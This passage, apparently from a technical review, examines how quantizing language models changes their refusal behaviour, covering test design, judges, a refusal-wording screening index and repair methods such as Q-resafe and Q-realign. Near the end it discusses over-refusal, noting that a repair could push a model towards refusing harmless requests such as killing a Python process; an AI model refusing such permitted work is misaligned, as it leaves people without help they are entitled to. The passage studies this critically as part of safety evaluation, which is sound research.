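A useful comparison changes one thing at a time. Blagojevich and Sunderland's noise-floor study is a good template. They ran the 16-bit weights in both vLLM and llama.cpp, so that each quantized build had a baseline in its own engine, and they measured the effects of restarts, batch size and kernels separately. An evaluator with less time could run the original and changed builds in the engine that will serve them and restart each at least once.

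Kadadekar's batching paper adds that the test should use the real service's batch setting and kernels, and should include ordinary test questions to show whether refusals change more than other answers do. It suggests checking the effect of quantization first, then batching, and only then the mix of requests in a batch.

The evidence for testing the batch setting is weak when a model computes at 16 bits, because real changes were rare in Kadadekar's data and the kernel experiment covered only three small models. It is stronger for builds that round activations, where Abbas and colleagues saw far more labels change with the order of the requests.

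Kadadekar proposes comparing a model's text at different batch sizes to decide how much testing it needs. Models that changed their wording more also tended to have more label changes. The comparison takes little work and needs no judge, but it can only identify models that deserve a closer look, since many changes in wording are harmless.

### Are 8 bits safer than 4?

Using 8 bits where memory allows is sensible, and most of the evidence supports it. Abbas and colleagues found no significant change in over-refusal at 8 bits in any of their eight very small models. The largest change was 3.6 points, compared with 22.4 at 4 bits. Kaya's 8-bit builds also showed no significant shift in harmful replies.

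The advantage over the better 4-bit formats is less clear. In Kadadekar's data, the largest change in the judged refusal rate was 2.6 points for the 8-bit GGUF format and 2.7 points for Q4_K_M. That comparison included only four 8-bit builds, because the two largest models had 8-bit baselines. Kadadekar nevertheless treats Q5_K_M (between 5 and 6 bits per weight) as the lowest format to consider, and still recommends reviewing each build.

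Refusal rates can also change a lot in 8-bit builds. SmolLM2-1.7B refused about 9 percentage points more often with 8-bit weights and activations than at 16 bits. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* describes the fall in one model's refusal rate from 10.2% to 7.3% as the largest relative loss at 4 bits, but only the second largest overall on that test. If both statements are right, an 8-bit build lost an even larger share of its refusals.

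People whose hardware has limited memory face a different choice, because an 8-bit model with 7 billion weights takes up about as much space as a 4-bit model with 14 billion. Comparing two formats of the same model doesn't show which of these two models would refuse more reliably.

### Using more than one judge

A second judge can reveal that the first is unreliable for a particular build. Kadadekar flags any build for which the keyword list and the language-model judge differ by at least 20 points. The largest gap was 65 points, for Mistral-7B at Q4_K_M, so the keyword results alone would have been badly misleading for that model.

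A second judge can also be cheap. Kadadekar's check with Claude Sonnet 4 cost about $25. Claude's labels differed from the earlier ones mainly on harmful content with a disclaimer, which Claude judged more strictly.

Agreement between two language models is limited evidence that they are right, because they can make the same mistakes. Kadadekar used no human labels to check either judge. Adding a third model might expose more doubtful cases, but someone still has to read a sample of the replies to find out which judge is right.

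### A screen based on how refusals begin

In Kadadekar's data, builds that had lost many refusals also worded the remaining ones less consistently. The Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI) uses this pattern to choose which builds need a full safety test. It compares a build with its original on four features:

- the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening
- the number of different openings divided by the number of refusals
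- how evenly the refusals are spread across the openings, measured by entropy
- the average length of a refusal in tokens

In one set of replies that Kadadekar examined, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 79 of 100 requests and opened every refusal with the same phrase, so the first feature is 1 and the second is 1/79. If a 4-bit copy used ten different openings, the first would fall and the second would rise.

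The index is a weighted sum:

$$\mathrm{RTSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the size of the change in feature $i$, rescaled so that the smallest change in Kadadekar's data is 0 and the largest is 1. Each weight $w_i$ is proportional to how strongly that feature's changes correlated with lost refusals. A score below 0.10 means low risk, and 0.40 or more means high risk. The GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.43. The share of its most common opening had fallen by 33.5 points, and its refusals were 68 tokens longer on average.

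Kadadekar applied the index to 45 changed builds. Ten were dangerous, meaning they had lost many refusals but little or no quality. The index flagged all ten for further testing and classed 23 of the other builds as low risk. The best single feature, the number of different openings per refusal, flagged nine of the ten when it also classed 23 builds as low risk.

These results are biased in the index's favor, because Kadadekar set the weights and cutoffs using the same 45 builds on which the index was tested. Kadadekar then left out one build at a time, refitted the weights on the other 44 and scored the missing build. The index still caught all ten dangerous builds, but other builds of the same model remained in the data each time, and the features and cutoffs stayed the same. Leaving out every build of a model at once would be a harder test. Even without these problems, catching ten out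 of ten is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%.

Format names identify the dangerous builds almost as well as the index does. All ten dangerous builds used AWQ, GPTQ or one of the two lowest GGUF formats, Q3_K_S and Q2_K. Testing every build in those four formats would have caught all ten and left 22 as low risk, one fewer than the index. This rule also benefits from hindsight, but it needs no calculation. Because the AWQ and GPTQ builds also ran in a different engine, the index may partly reflect the change of engine.

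The best single feature also partly measures the refusal rate. If a model uses five different openings in 200 refusals, the feature is 0.025. If the model then refuses only 50 requests with the same five openings, the feature rises to 0.10, although the wording is no more varied. If the model refuses nothing, there is no wording to compare. When Kadadekar tried the index on Vicuna-13B, which had refused none of 100 jailbreak prompts, the score was 0, nominally the lowest risk. The software marked the features as missing, and Kadadekar treats the result as insufficient data.

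The index saves little work, because an evaluator must run harmful prompts through both builds and identify the refusals to calculate it, which is most of a direct safety test. Kadadekar presents it as a way to find builds that need further testing, not as proof that the others are safe, and advises recalibrating it for a new set-up. It may be most useful for deciding which replies a person should read first.

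### Can lost refusals be restored?

The easiest repair may be to use another rounding method, since Kaya found that builds of one model with the same number of bits could behave differently. Anyone who tries several methods and keeps the best one should test it again on new prompts, because the top score among several usually makes a method look better than it is.

Other repairs change how the weights are rounded or train the model further. In *Q-resafe*, Chen and colleagues propose a patch for quantized models. In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) present a related method that protects safety during rounding. Tan and colleagues instead use rounding to restore safety lost in earlier fine-tuning.

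| Method | Main result | Cost for a model with 7 billion weights | Main measure of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-resafe | Llama-2-7B, 4-bit: successful harmful requests fell from 42.2% to 1.8% | 1.2 GPU-hours | Text matching on AdvBench |
| Contrastive alignment loss | Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit: safety score of 60.1, against 57.5 for the best rival and 62.6 for the original | About 26 minutes on one A100 GPU | Multiple-choice questions |
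| Q-realign | Fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, 8-bit: harmful replies fell from 40.4% to 7.9% | About 40 minutes on one RTX 4090 GPU | Harm classifier on AdvBench |

These methods address the weights. A rounded cache needs its own fix, such as using separate scales or keeping a few layers at 16 bits. Batch-invariant kernels address only differences caused by batching.

### Training a build to copy the original's replies

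Q-resafe gives each training prompt to the original and to the quantized build. It treats the original's reply, $y_w$, as better than the build's reply, $y_l$, so nobody has to label them. It then trains the build with direct preference optimisation, a standard way of teaching a model to favour one reply over another:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_Q(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{Q_0}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_Q(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{Q_0}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

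Here $\pi_{Q_0}$ is the build before the patch, $\pi_Q$ is the build during training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how strongly the preferences count. The loss falls when the build becomes more likely to give the original model's reply and less likely to give its own earlier reply.

To limit side effects, the method changes only the weights that seem most important for safety. It scores each weight by multiplying its value by the gradient, which estimates how much a change in that weight would affect the reply. The default setting updates the top 60%, so it changes most of the weights. Updating only the top 20% took 0.5 GPU-hours, and 13.9% of harmful requests still succeeded.

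Choosing which weights to update appears to save time more than it improves safety. On one 4-bit build, ordinary preference training on the same kind of data reached the same 2.4% success rate as Q-resafe, but took 3.8 GPU-hours, compared with 1.2 for Q-resafe.

The main result may also be weak evidence of damage from rounding. The unpatched rate of 42.2% is almost identical to the rate for the QLoRA build, which had received extra training. In another test, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on ten harmful examples. With training alone, harmful requests succeeded 50.0% of the time on a 16-bit Llama-2-7B. They succeeded 71% to 85% of the time with the three ordinary 4-bit methods and 13.5% with Q-resafe. Training therefore did much of the damage, though rounding may have added to it.

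A version for AWQ avoids training and keeps the important weights at 16 bits. In the sampling setting where AWQ did worst, this version reduced the success rate from 42.4% to 25.0%, close to the original model's 25.1%. But if it also protected 60% of the weights, the average would be about 11 bits per weight, which would lose most of the memory saving.

Kadadekar partly supports protecting particular weights. In the AWQ and GPTQ builds, the neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts took on 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others. But this was equally true of builds that had not become dangerous, so the extra error doesn't explain which builds lose their refusals.

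### Protecting safety while rounding

Wee and colleagues work with builds that round both weights and activations to 4 bits. Methods for such builds often rescale or rotate the numbers first. If $W$ is a weight matrix, $X$ its input and $T$ an invertible matrix, then

$$WX = (WT)(T^{-1}X)$$

The result is the same before rounding, but a good choice of $T$ spreads out the extreme values so that rounding does less damage. Most methods choose $T$ to keep the build's output close to the original's. Wee and colleagues also push the build away from the base model, the version from before the developer trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests:

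$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{chat}}\,\|\,p_{\text{build}}) - 0.75\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_{\text{build}})$$

The first part covers the chat model's 500 most likely tokens, and the second covers the 500 on which the chat and base models differ most. The method needs only 128 samples of encyclopedia text and no harmful prompts, and it adds about four minutes to the 22 minutes that the best competing method takes. But it requires the base model, which some developers don't release.

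The loss can keep falling after the build matches the chat model, so the build can overshoot it. Suppose a token has a probability of 10% in the base model and 1% in the chat model. As the build's probability for that token drops from 1% towards zero, the reward for moving away from the base model outweighs the penalty for giving the token too little probability. This contradicts Wee and colleagues' argument that a simpler version of the loss is lowest when the build matches the chat model exactly. When they gave the second part of the loss full weight and applied it to the whole vocabulary, perplexity rose from about 8 to 69,031. Limiting the tokens and the weight prevented this collapse, but a milder overshoot could still make the build more cautious than the chat model.

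The gains are modest. On SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions about safety, the method beat its best rival by 2.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.8 for Llama-2-7B and 0.3 for Qwen2-7B. The 2.6-point gain is probably too high, because the settings were chosen for scoring best on that same model and test. The chosen settings scored 60.1, while nearby settings scored between 58.1 and 59.7, still above the rival's 57.5.

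Picking the safe answer from a list is also different from refusing a request. Wee and colleagues provide better evidence about refusals with AdvBench, where their method had the lowest success rate for harmful requests, but that result comes from one model, Qwen2-7B.

### Using quantization to undo fine-tuning

Tan and colleagues start from the finding that an aligned model's activations differ clearly between harmful and harmless prompts, and that fine-tuning blurs the difference. They train a simple linear classifier on each layer of the aligned model to separate the two. When they later quantize a fine-tuned copy, they adjust the rounding so that harmless prompts keep their activations while harmful ones move further to the harmful side of the classifier's boundary. For a harmful prompt with activation $\hat h$, the loss is

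$$\log\left(1+e^{-(w\cdot \hat h+b)}\right)$$

where $w$ and $b$ define the boundary. The loss shrinks as the activation moves further to that side. This step uses 150 harmful and 50 harmless prompts.

The repaired model in the table had been fine-tuned on data that was 5% harmful. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 48.0% to 47.2%. At 8 bits, the method also reduced harmful replies from more than 60% to less than 6% on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. These results show that the choice of rounding can strengthen refusals, but not that the method restores refusals lost through rounding.

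The experiments also produced a misleading safety score. With both weights and activations at 4 bits, harmful replies fell to 2.9%, lower than at 8 bits, but accuracy on the knowledge test dropped to 28.4% and the text became less coherent. Tan and colleagues call the low rate of harmful replies meaningless.

### Checking that a repair worked

A repair creates another build, so it needs the same tests as any other change. Chen and colleagues checked their text matching against HarmBench's classifier only on the original and unpatched builds, where the two agreed to within a point. Patched builds most need a second judge, because training on the original's replies could make them use its refusal phrases more often, which would raise the refusal count from text matching even if some answers remained harmful.

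Over-refusal is the larger gap. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues tested it, although both measured general ability. A model can score well on general knowledge and still refuse to explain how to kill a Python process. Q-realign illustrates the risk. Its classifiers learned to separate harmful prompts from ordinary instructions, so they may not distinguish dangerous requests from safe ones that only sound dangerous, and the repair could push both towards refusal.
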